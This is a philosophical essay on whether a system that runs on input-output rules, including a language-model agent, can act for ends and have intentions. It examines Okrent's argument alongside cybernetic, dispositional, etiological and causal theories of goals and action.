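# Can a system that follows input-output rules act for ends and have intentions?

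## The question and the notions it uses

Philosophers of action distinguish bringing something about from trying to bring it about. A thermostat set to twenty degrees keeps a room near that temperature by turning the heating on when the air cools and off when it warms. A person who feeds a stove all evening gets the same result, and she is trying to keep the room warm. Most people would say the thermostat isn't trying, or would say it is but add that they don't quite mean it. Either way, they would find it hard to name what the thermostat lacks.

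The same doubt applies to computers, because a program fixes what a machine will do with each input, much as the thermostat's wiring does. One tradition in philosophy holds that only something that acts for ends has intentions, and that acting for an end differs from producing a result. On that view, it is not obvious that a machine running on input-output rules could have intentions. In *Why the Mind Isn't a Program*, Mark Okrent (1996) draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that no program can define what it is to have intentions, but that a computer running a program might have them anyway. Whether both claims can be true depends on what one means by "program", "intention" and "define".

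### Rule-governed systems

In a rule-governed input-output system, the inputs, the internal state and a set of formal rules determine the outputs or their probabilities. The rules are formal in that they apply to a symbol or signal because of its shape or value, regardless of its meaning. For example, a formal rule can produce the reply "take an umbrella" for the string "rain", and it would produce the same reply if "rain" meant something else.

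The crudest member of the class is a lookup table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined one that holds conversations. Its programmers list every string of sentences that could be typed in an hour and in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. The list is extremely long but finite, since English has finitely many words. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C, and the machine repeats the process with the strings that begin with A, B, C, continuing in this way until the hour is up.

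Most machines also have an internal state that changes as they run. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave a simple example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A wheel makes a third of a turn each second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its positions. A small table can describe the whole machine.

| | Wheel at 1 | Wheel at 2 | Wheel at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
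| Next position, lever off | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Next position, lever on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lamp | dark | dark | lit |

With the lever off, the input is the same every second, but the lamp lights only every third second, so predicting when it lights requires knowing the wheel's position as well as the lever's. Computer scientists call this kind of device a finite automaton, or finite state machine.

In *The nature of mental states*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) extended the idea to include chance. The table of what he called a Probabilistic Automaton gives, for each state *s* and each complete set of sensory inputs *i*, the probability of every next state, P(*s′* | *s*, *i*), and of every motor output, P(*o* | *s*, *i*). The wheel and lamp are a special case, where all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

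A digital computer has a program in place of the written-out table. Its state is whatever its store currently holds, and a typical instruction tells it to go to a particular instruction if a given position contains 0, and otherwise to carry on with the next one. Such a program only manipulates symbols, so to deal with a room or a road it also needs entry rules, which turn sensor readings into symbols, and exit rules, which turn symbols into the movements of a motor. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a current version of this arrangement for an agent built on a language model. One function turns the agent's history of interaction into a finite text, the model generates more text from it, and a deterministic parser extracts the command to execute from the generated text. That text may contain a lot of reasoning, but only the extracted command affects the environment.

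The language model in the middle is a neural network, and it follows input-output rules in the sense that, once it is trained, its weights and arithmetic fix the output probabilities for every input. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to it and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer yields a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The word "rule" may still seem out of place, because nobody wrote the weights by hand and none of them resembles an instruction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such networks as learning tasks from data rather than following explicitly programmed rules, which is right about where the behaviour comes from.

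Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved as much for any model that generates text token by token from a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the stretch of text it can take in at once), whatever its architecture. Each possible content of the window is a state. Generating a token moves the system to a new state by adding that token to the end and, if the window was already full, dropping the oldest one. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of length K, there are T + T² + … + Tᴷ states, and the model supplies the probability of each move. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone fixes the odds of the next one. To illustrate this, they trained a small GPT-type model on a sequence of 0s and 1s with a window of three. It had 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and they could extract its entire 14-by-14 table of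 probabilities by prompting it with the possible strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they estimated that the table has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, far too many to write out. GPT-3 still has far fewer states than the Manchester computer Turing was using in 1950, which by his estimate had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A network that learned its weights still follows fixed input-output rules. Turing noted that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so cannot change. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules of operation stay the same, like the Constitution of the United States as ordinary laws change under it. In terms of the table, we can count the weights as part of the internal state and the training examples as inputs, so the procedure for updating the weights is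 one more fixed rule. A network that keeps learning after its release therefore stays in the class, with a larger state. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, discussing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, made the same point about programs that search by rules of thumb and learn what is useful, noting that the program and the machine's earlier states still determine its later ones.

A system that follows input-output rules can still be unpredictable in practice. Turing wrote a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it. A machine with a random element still counts as following input-output rules, because the rules then fix the probability of each output.

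More memory doesn't do so either, though it can make a machine much more powerful. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite state machine. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), a fixed transformer (the network design behind most language models) that calculates with finite precision cannot do everything that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited storage) can, but an agent that runs transformers in a loop with a memory and some simple tools can. A Turing machine runs entirely on a table of rules, though, so the stronger agent is still rule-governed.

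The definition does need a restriction. Putnam remarked that everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some description. If any description will do, people belong to the class too, and then some of its members obviously have intentions. The question is worth asking only about systems that actually work by the rules in the description, as a computer works by its program. (Human beings may turn out to be such systems as well; Okrent leaves that open.)

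Systems in the class can also arrive at their outputs in different ways. Block thought his conversation machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" because of how it produced its replies, and he allowed that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own. Present language models are not lookup tables in his sense. They memorise some of their training text, as Millière and Buckner note, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in it.

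### Intentions, ends and actions

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something, whether or not the thing exists. A child's belief that unicorns are mammals has it, though there are no unicorns. An intention is one kind of state with intentionality, the state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. A man who decides on Monday to repaint his front door on Saturday has an intention all week, before he does any painting. When he paints the door on purpose on Saturday, that is an intentional action. If he then backs into the wet door and gets paint on his coat, he has done something, but not intentionally.

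Okrent uses "having intentions" broadly, to mean having any states with intentionality, including beliefs and hopes. He does so because having one such state seems to require having others. Jane, for example, can't believe that a gun is loaded unless she believes many other things. The broad usage can mislead, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because an intention in the narrow sense is one of these states. Any requirement for having such states at all is therefore also a requirement for having an intention.

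An end is what someone or something acts for, even if it never comes about. An outcome is whatever results from behaviour, whether or not anyone aimed at it. The warm room was certainly an outcome of the thermostat's working, but the question is whether it was also an end.

Philosophers disagree about what makes behaviour an intentional action. On the causal theory of action, it is intentional because suitable mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. On a teleological account, it is intentional because it is directed at an end, and this directedness does not reduce to causation by mental states. A reading by Ned Block in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* gives an example that suits the causal theory. Motions that amount to throwing if one mental cause produces them might be a dance to get the ants off if another does. A defender of the teleological account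 can also describe the case, by saying that the motions were for sending a ball somewhere or for getting rid of ants. The two sides then disagree about which description explains the other.

### Two questions about machines

Okrent separates two questions that people tend to run together. The definitional question is: what is it to have intentions? The instance question is: which actual things, machines included, have them? (Heidegger would have called the first a question of being and the second an "ontic" one.)

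One kind of answer to the definitional question would settle both. If having intentions just is running a certain program, then any machine that runs the program has intentions. This idea had some plausibility because programs had behaved rationally in narrow, well-defined areas, which suggested that a larger program might behave rationally in general. If thinking consists in being rational, such a program would seem to specify what thinking is.

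Putnam had proposed something close to this for pain. He hypothesised that pain is a functional state, and that being capable of feeling pain is having a machine table of the appropriate kind. He meant "is" as in "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy", which describes what temperature is rather than what the word means. A person can know that the stove is hot without ever having heard of molecules. The definitional question is likewise about what having intentions consists in. But Putnam offered an empirical hypothesis, whereas Okrent argues from the nature of intentionality.

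If having intentions does not consist in running any program, it does not follow that a machine running a program lacks intentions. Similarly, being money does not consist in being a piece of paper, since coins and bank balances are money and most paper is not, yet a twenty-dollar bill is both. It is paper because of its material and money because of the way people treat it. Putnam's case against identifying mental states with brain states has the same structure. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while hunger goes with different physical-chemical states in each, then hunger does not consist in the mammal's state, even though the mammal is hungry.

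According to Okrent, Dreyfus took Heidegger to support two conclusions: that programmed behaviour cannot define thought, and that a digital computer is very unlikely ever to think. Okrent accepts the first but denies that Heidegger's work supports the second. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake in current debates, the redescription fallacy. People infer that because developers train language models to predict the next token, the models do nothing else and so cannot reason.

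Still, even if having intentions doesn't consist in following rules, it doesn't follow that a machine that runs on rules can have intentions. Two properties can be distinct and also incompatible, as being odd and being even are. It takes further argument to show whether running on rules excludes having intentions, as being even excludes being odd, or is compatible with it, as being made of paper is compatible with being money.

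Without Heidegger's vocabulary, the argument goes like this:

1. Something has intentions only if it acts for ends.
2. Input-output rules do not fix whether a system acts for an end. One reason is that what a system aims at and what it brings about can come apart.
3. So no set of such rules defines what it is to have intentions. If some set did, every system that satisfied it would have intentions and hence, by step 1, would act for ends. The rules would then have fixed that the system acts for ends, which step 2 rules out.
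4. Whether a particular rule-governed machine has intentions is a further question, because a machine might satisfy its rules and also, for some other reason, act for ends.

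## Acting for an end and producing an outcome

Okrent thinks that input-output rules don't determine what end a system acts for, because someone can act for an end that never comes about, and can bring about something she wasn't acting for. He cites his 1991 paper, *Teleological Underdetermination*, for both observations. For example, a woman might dig all afternoon for a buried pipe and find only clay, while her neighbour strikes the pipe by accident when planting a rose. Producing an outcome is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having acted for it.

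Few people would dispute this. But Okrent infers from it that no rules about a system's actual inputs and outputs can capture the requirement that it act for ends, and that inference can be challenged. If some pattern of inputs and outputs did amount to acting for an end, a program that guaranteed the pattern would also guarantee that the system acted for an end, and the second step of his case against defining intentions by a program would fail. From the 1940s on, some scientists and philosophers tried to find such a pattern.

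### A machine in a corridor

Suppose a machine starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and always steps right. A coin always lies in cell 5, which has a wall to its right. Each of a hundred runs produces the same record: cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, coin.

Three descriptions fit every line of the record. The machine may be going down the corridor for the coin. It may be going for the right-hand wall, with the coin just happening to lie next to the wall. Or it may not be going for anything, and a motor turns until the corridor ends. Another hundred runs of the same sort wouldn't help a reader choose between these descriptions.

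Changing the corridor might let us distinguish between the three descriptions. Suppose the machine can also step left and shove obstacles, and has a sensor that detects the coin from any cell. We would then expect different behavior under each description.

| | With a block in cell 4 | With the coin in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For the coin | Tries to get past the block | Stops in cell 2 |
| For the right-hand wall | Tries to get past the block | Goes on to cell 5 |
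| For nothing | Repeats the same step against the block | Goes on to cell 5 |

The block distinguishes a machine whose movement is directed at something further along from one that merely steps. It doesn't show whether the machine is going for the coin or the wall, since both lie beyond cell 4. A negative result also shows little, because a machine that keeps pressing against the block may still be going for the coin but have no better method, like a person who keeps pulling at a locked door. If so, it is acting for an end and failing, as in the first of Okrent's two observations.

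Moving the coin to cell 2 separates it from the wall, so a machine that stops there was neither heading for the wall nor merely stepping. But it might have been going for something metallic, or for whatever sets off its sensor, and we would need to try a brass washer or a magnet to find out. If its sensor works, a machine that carries on to cell 5 presumably wasn't going for the coin. Without a sensor, it could be heading for the place where the coin has always been, as people go to the usual drawer for scissors that someone has moved. The test can also produce Okrent's second case, because a machine that scoops up whatever lies in its path will collect the coin on its way to the wall without having gone for it.

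### The record and the program

Okrent speaks of *actual* inputs and outputs, which are all that the record of the hundred runs lists. The record doesn't show what the machine was going for, or whether it was going for anything. A program also fixes what the machine would do with a block in cell 4 or the coin in cell 2, even if nobody ever puts them there. At least three programs could have produced the record: one that steps towards the coin wherever the coin is, one that looks for a way to the right-hand wall, and one that steps right at every tick. They differ only in what the machine would do in runs that never took place.

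One can accept both of Okrent's observations and still reject his conclusion by holding that ends consist in how a system would behave across a range of circumstances. On this view, a machine that fails to reach the coin today is still acting to reach it, because its program would take it there in most arrangements of the corridor. Similarly, a lump of sugar that never gets wet is soluble because it would dissolve in water. By itself, the difference between ends and outcomes shows that a log of a system's behaviour doesn't fix its ends, but leaves open whether the whole program does.

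To show this about the program, we would need two systems that run the same program, only one of which acts for the end in question. If a program is just a set of formal rules, something like this is easy to find. Take the rules "on 0, step right" and "on 1, stop". A machine following them stops at a coin if we wire its input to a coin detector, and at a wall if we wire it to a wall detector. A defender of programs can reply that the entry rules for the sensors are part of the program, so the two machines run different programs. The example also shows at most that the rules leave open *which* end a machine has, whereas Okrent needs them to leave open *whether* it has any end, because his conclusion is about what it takes to have intentions at all.

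(He also argues that rules about what a system will do can't capture what it should do. That argument is aimed at programs as such and doesn't depend on the record.)

People who tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour also turned from the record of what a system did to what it would do. The objections they met show how much this helps.

### Feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made an early attempt to distinguish acting for an end from producing an outcome. They called active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they thought the distinction worth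 keeping because of cases like these. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its movement isn't purposeful because it isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun isn't purposeful either, because it can be fired at random, but a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful.

They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. In the corridor, this gap is the error *c* − *x*, where *x* is the machine's cell and *c* is the coin's cell. The machine steps right when the error is positive, steps left when it is negative, and stops when it is zero. With the coin in cell 5, the error runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the machine takes four steps to the right, as in the record. With the coin in cell 2, the error runs 1, 0, and the machine stops there. A machine that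 always steps right does not use this error, so feedback is a real difference between the two machines' programs.

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. Okrent could agree, but he couldn't accept that acting for an end is only feedback, because then a set of rules would define it.

The feedback account can identify the goal of some systems that fail to reach it. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, turn back too strongly, overshoot further on the other side, and end up missing the light altogether. The paper compares this to a patient with a diseased cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. In both cases the error steers the movement throughout, so we can tell what the goal was.

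The feedback account explains behaviour less well when nothing corrects it along the way. The paper suggests that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, yet it also gives examples of purposeful behaviour that has none while it is under way. A snake strikes too fast for its eyes to guide the strike, and a machine can be set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. That machine is like a corridor machine with the fixed instruction to take four steps right and stop. It doesn't respond to its goal, so if it is purposeful, the obvious explanation is that somebody aimed it.

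Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined the 1943 paper's definitions. The paper counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and Taylor noted that a static object among moving ones would then be behaving. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation", and that in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. That is a very weak condition for a goal to meet. In Taylor's restatement, an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour indirectly act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This definition doesn't mention a goal, and it is not obvious why it would exclude a ball rolling up the side of a bowl, since the climb brings on the force that pulls the ball back.

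### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to identify goal-directed systems by the overall pattern of their behaviour. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) sets out the two notions they relied on. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, to stay on course. A falcon hunting prey is both, because it heads for the prey from anywhere in a field and changes its flight if the prey moves or a tree gets in the way. On this view, a goal-directed system is one that is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome.

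Both notions are purely causal, so the definition doesn't presuppose a purpose. It also doesn't depend on a system's history or designer. A system that came together by accident could have a goal, and a designed system may lack the goal its designer intended. Tugby takes an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), in which a weapon might be organised so that it goes after innocent people, whatever its designer intended.

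If the definition worked, Okrent's second step would fail. One can tell from a program whether a machine will reach cell 5 from various starting cells and get around various obstacles, so the program would determine whether reaching cell 5 was one of the machine's goals. The definition has long faced three objections, for which Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) is the usual reference.

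### Goals that are not there

Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat doesn't reach a mouse by any route, so if having a goal means having a record of reaching it, this cat has no goal. If we drop the requirement of success, we need another way to tell that the cat is waiting for a mouse rather than a bird, because its crouching fits both.

Tugby argues that we can't repair the definition by saying that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had come out. This repair again moves from the record to the program. Suppose that the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, and the cat would forget the mouse. Then the cat wouldn't have caught the mouse, but it was still waiting for one. Scheffler's own example shows the opposite problem. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone after it, but it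 wasn't crouching there for cream.

Adding that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered doesn't solve the problem, because the list of possible interferences never ends. And if we define interference as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, we have said only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Tugby points out that philosophers had the same problem defining dispositions. For example, they might define a live wire as one through which current would flow on contact with a conductor. But if a device cuts the power at the instant of contact, no current flows, even though the wire was live until then. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains why such conditionals are true, rather than consisting in them, though he doesn't claim to have shown that no analysis could succeed.

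These examples are a stronger objection to the definition than to the program. Each is a counterexample to a single conditional, but a program determines an enormous number of conditionals together. These include what the cat would do if a mouse appeared and there were no salmon, and what would make it stop crouching. If someone had plugged the hole, the cat would have left, but moving the cream from the larder would have made no difference. Given all these conditionals, it is fairly clear that the cat was waiting for a mouse. So the examples show that no short formula of the type "if M appeared, the cat would catch it" defines having a goal, but not that two cats could agree in every such respect and still have different goals.

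Tugby takes a closer example from Douglas Ehring, a bird of prey whose goal is to kill but which systematically misses the killing spot and generally only wounds its prey. We can add a second bird that always does exactly what the first does in the same circumstances, but whose goal is to wound. If such a pair could exist, even a complete account of what a system would do would not determine its goal. But it is hard to say what would make killing the first bird's goal. Perhaps it would strike again if it saw the prey get up, but then the two birds would behave differently. If they behave identically, the difference has to lie inside them or in their past.

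Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that it is better to identify an organism's goal by something inside it than by its behaviour. His example of an absent goal is a salmon on its way to a natal stream that has dried up. He argues that none of the salmon's actual behaviour singles out the stream as its goal, though hypothetical behaviour might help. The biologist Ernst Mayr had also appealed to something internal, describing a goal-directed process as one guided by an evolved program that encodes the goal. Mayr's view is nearly the opposite of Okrent's. Okasha thinks the genome is a poor candidate for such a program because it responds too much to its surroundings, and he prefers to speak of an inner state that represents the goal. A system could compare that state with its actual state and act to reduce the difference.

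The best answer to the problem of absent goals is probably that a system can represent a goal that is never reached. Even a thermostat suggests how this might work, since its dial stays at twenty degrees when the heater has broken and the room will never get that warm. But it isn't clear that a dial setting represents anything, and Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally have representations. Nor can one infer a representation from clever behaviour. Okasha describes the hunting spider Portia, which scans the terrain and then makes a detour to its prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments show that the spider picks its direction by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, even though its behaviour looks like planning.

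Okrent has his own reason to reject the answer. He thinks the goal-directedness of behaviour comes before the content of mental states, which he defends at length in *Rational Animals*. If an inner representation gave behaviour its goal, the content would come first.

### Too many goals

In the corridor, the coin and the wall always went together. Garson gives a less artificial case in a review of Okrent's *Nature and Normativity*. A mouse runs towards some cheese and eats it, and it always defecates after eating cheese. Its running is plastic and persistent with respect to eating the cheese, and therefore also with respect to defecating, so on the standard accounts both are goals of the running.

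The best reply is to separate the two outcomes, as we did by moving the coin. We could give the mouse cheese that it digests completely, and see whether it still runs. We could also put a laxative somewhere else, and see whether the mouse runs there. In a similar test that Okasha takes from Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for some outcome, and the experimenter then conditions the rat to find that outcome unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit, and if it stops, that is evidence that the outcome was its goal. To run this test on the mouse, we would make the cheese unattractive without changing its effect on the bowels.

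All of these are facts about what the mouse would do in other situations, so someone who thinks the whole program determines the end can appeal to them too. The reply fails only where the outcomes occur together in every possible situation, as when catching a mouse involves moving some air. Perhaps nothing settles which outcome is the end in those cases. Okasha remarks that picking out "the" function of a trait from a long chain of effects is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal.

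Another response is to accept that there are many goals and assign them to different systems. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) discusses a bird that eats insects. Eating them serves the bird's survival, and arguably also the survival of its species and genes and the equilibrium of the insect population. On this view, goals can still be objective, provided that the nature of each system grounds the goals we ascribe to it. This is reasonable for the bird, but it doesn't help with the mouse, where a single animal seems to have an extra goal.

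### Balls and bowls

The remaining objection is the most serious, because it concerns whether a system has a goal at all. A toad that turns its head to strike at a worm has one. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl doesn't. Yet the ball gets to the bottom from any point on the side, and if we flick it away, it comes back. Garson calls this the problem of vacuity and thinks it may be the worst one for accounts of this kind. (He presses it against Okrent's later theory of organisms as well, with a candle flame in place of the ball.)

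The problem arises even for the corridor machine that only steps right. If it starts in cell 3, it still ends up at the wall, and if we push it back two cells, it returns to the wall. One might object that the machine makes no compensating change, since it does the same thing at every tick. That objection doesn't apply to the ball, because gravity pulls it back harder along the slope the further up the side we push it.

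Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers what that independence might mean. His example of a system that should meet this requirement is the one that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it.

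If a system counted as goal-directed whenever at least two independent variables governed its behaviour, a simple pendulum would be excluded, but one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature, would qualify. Requiring two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles, would still admit a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, because both gravity and magnetism bring the bob back. If the two forces also had to be coordinated, the kidneys and the muscles would be excluded, since each responds only to the concentration of water and not to the other. Nor can we require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones, because the two balance in a goal-directed system that is working properly.

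Nagel's final version allows for such a balance if the system itself brings it about. He had in mind the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. Once someone disconnects the governor, no law of nature ties the spread of its arms to the speed of the engine. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, because if we smash the bowl, nothing balances the forces that push the marble. He concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

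If we accepted that marbles and pendulums have goals, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the concept would no longer distinguish anything, as Nagel himself saw. Nor would accepting this help Okrent's opponents. If having an end were this easy, a program's securing one would be no evidence that the machine comes anywhere near having intentions.

### Goals in the eye of the observer

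According to Garson, the usual solution is to make goals depend on us. He reports that Nagel came to hold that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how humans analyse it, and that the biologist Daniel McShea made it depend on what we know. On such a view, the toad and the ball differ because we find it useful to explain the toad by a goal, perhaps because we know much more about how the ball works. In the corridor, a description in terms of the coin may suit an observer who wants to predict what happens when the coin moves, while a description in terms of a motor may suit a mechanic.

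Okasha, by contrast, reads Nagel as having assumed all along that goals are objective. But Nagel's remarks about the governor give Garson some support. Nagel wrote that if we counted the link between the governor and the engine's speed among the laws of nature, we could no longer call the engine goal-directed. Whether the engine has a goal would then depend partly on what we choose to treat as a law. McShea and Babcock (2024) have since criticized the use of sharp dichotomies throughout this area in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*.

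The observer-relative view has some support. Okasha points out that people call the growth of a tadpole, the migration of birds, the writing of an article and the running of an engine goal-directed, though knowing how one works doesn't help us understand the others. They may have in common only that they remind us of someone trying to do something. Psychologists have also found that people see purposes where there are none, from an early age. If this explains why we call things goal-directed, then the philosophers' confident judgments about the pendulum reflect their own psychology.

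But Bedau lists three awkward consequences of the view. There would have been no goal-directed systems without human beings. Forms of life that nobody ever discovers would have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in them. And a person who cares very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl would give the marble a goal.

If ends depend on observers, then Okrent's second step is true, since a program doesn't include the observer and so doesn't fix the ends. But he can't accept this view of ends, because his first step was that only things that act for ends have intentions. An observer who interprets a machine has intentions, so she must act for ends, and those ends would depend on an observer in turn. Garson makes essentially the same objection to Okrent's later book, arguing that one can't use goals to explain how creatures with explanatory needs came to exist if goals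 depend on those needs.

### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

Charles Taylor, in 1964, and Larry Wright, in the 1970s, defined goals by how behaviour comes about. Wright's version is short. A system does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second clause is the more important one. Koons (1998) describes the idea as a kind of higher-order causation, in which one causal connection is itself a cause of something. Here, the fact that B leads to G helps to bring B about. He calls this the most promising direction in the literature, but adds that it is hard to make sense of.

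The formula rules out the ball, which rolls because of the slope underneath it, not because rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. If we sawed off the bottom of the bowl and put the ball back on the side, it would start rolling in exactly the same way. The formula can also distinguish the cheese from the defecation that follows. If the mouse learned to run that way because running got it cheese, then of the two, only the connection with cheese explains the running.

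Absent goals are harder to explain. A single failure is no problem, because crouching at mouseholes tends to result in catching mice even if it doesn't today. But people have also hunted unicorns, and no behaviour tends to result in catching a unicorn. Intuitively, the hunters set out because they *believed* their hunting would lead to one. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985), which largely defends Wright, concedes that the way common sense handles some of the counterexamples suggests a close connection between having a goal and having beliefs and desires. That connection would be unwelcome to Okrent for the same reason that inner representations are.

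Still, Wright's formula supplies a case against the whole program, which the separation of ends from outcomes couldn't. In the corridor without the block, the machine and the coin can each be in any of five cells, so a table with 25 entries can prescribe a move (left, right or stop) for every arrangement. One machine could acquire its table by trial and error, keeping the moves that took it to the coin. Another with the same sensors and motors could get the same table from a random draw, with a chance of one in about 847 billion. The two machines would do the same thing in any arrangement of the corridor. Yet the first steps towards the coin because doing so tends to get it there, while that tendency doesn't explain why the second does. If Wright is right, the first machine therefore acts for the end of reaching the coin and the second acts for no end, which is the difference Okrent needed.

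Someone who defines goals by plasticity and persistence will say that both machines are going for the coin, since on that view it doesn't matter how a system came to be organised. The case therefore depends on Wright's second clause, though the example of the ball and the bowl supports that clause.

The case is less clear if the machine has, instead of a table, a procedure that works out where each move would lead and then makes the one that leads to the coin. The fact that the move leads to the coin then seems to be part of what causes it, even if the program was drawn at random. One can object that the machine is moved only by its calculation of where the move leads, which would cause the same move even if it were mistaken. Anyone who still counts this as acting for an end must explain what makes the symbols in an accidental machine about the corridor. That is a question about intentionality,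 which Okrent hoped to answer by starting from ends.

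## Whether intentional action is explained by ends or by causes

Okrent's argument starts from the premise that something has intentions only if it acts for ends. Defenders of the causal theory of action, who explain an action by the mental states that produced it, need not reject this premise. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, notes that they and their opponents both take the explanation of an intentional action to be teleological, because it cites a goal, a purpose or a reason. They disagree about whether the explanation is also causal. On the causal theory, a woman who digs to find a pipe acts for that end because she wants to find it and believes that digging will help, and these states cause her to dig.

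This is a problem for Okrent's second step, the claim that input-output rules don't fix whether a system acts for an end. A program does fix which inner states a machine goes into and what each state makes it do. So he also needs the premise that ends don't reduce to inner causes of this kind.

### Davidson's challenge

Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with a 1963 paper that made the causal theory dominant. Until then, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything. In their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. They thought a reason explains an action by showing how it fits into a pattern that makes sense.

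Davidson agreed that reasons do this. On his account, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping it will do so. The same movement alerts a prowler outside, but the man has no such attitude and belief about alerting prowlers, so he doesn't alert the prowler for a reason.

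Davidson argued that someone can have an attitude and a belief that give him a reason to act, and do the act, without acting for that reason. For example, a man might want to lose weight and think cycling will help, but cycle to work only because the bus is unreliable. He cycles in order to lose weight only if he cycles because he wants to lose weight and thinks cycling will help. Davidson held that this "because" is causal.

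A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how one does it. Melden suggested that, in these circumstances, raising his arm is signalling. Davidson answered that the circumstances give the driver a reason to raise his arm but don't show that he raised it for that reason; he might have been waving to a friend.

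Many of Davidson's contemporaries were persuaded that reasons can't be causes, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and giving a reason often just redescribes the action, as when we call raising an arm a signal. Davidson also answered this objection, replying that we often describe events by their causes. When we say that someone was burned, we describe an injury by what caused it, but the heat is still distinct from the injury.

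Davidson's argument is a challenge rather than a proof. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004), his main argument that reasons are causes is that there is no real alternative. A defender of irreducible ends therefore has to supply one. The man wants to get to work and to become thinner, and cycling does both. If he is cycling only to get to work, something has to make that true.

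### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson's 1963 account gave only necessary conditions for acting for a reason. He later used an example to explain why he couldn't turn them into sufficient ones. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They are a reason for letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally.

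Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. The man meant to kill his victim, and his shot caused the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally.

David Armstrong answered the case of the pigs by requiring that the result come about at least roughly as the agent's reasoning laid out. The gunman planned to pull the trigger and wound his victim with the bullet, and the pigs were not part of that plan. Davidson wasn't sure that this requirement would work in general, and he thought the climber was a harder case because the trouble arises between the climber's mental states and the movement of his hand. Requiring a further want, such as a want to loosen his hold right now,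 doesn't help, because that want might unnerve him too.

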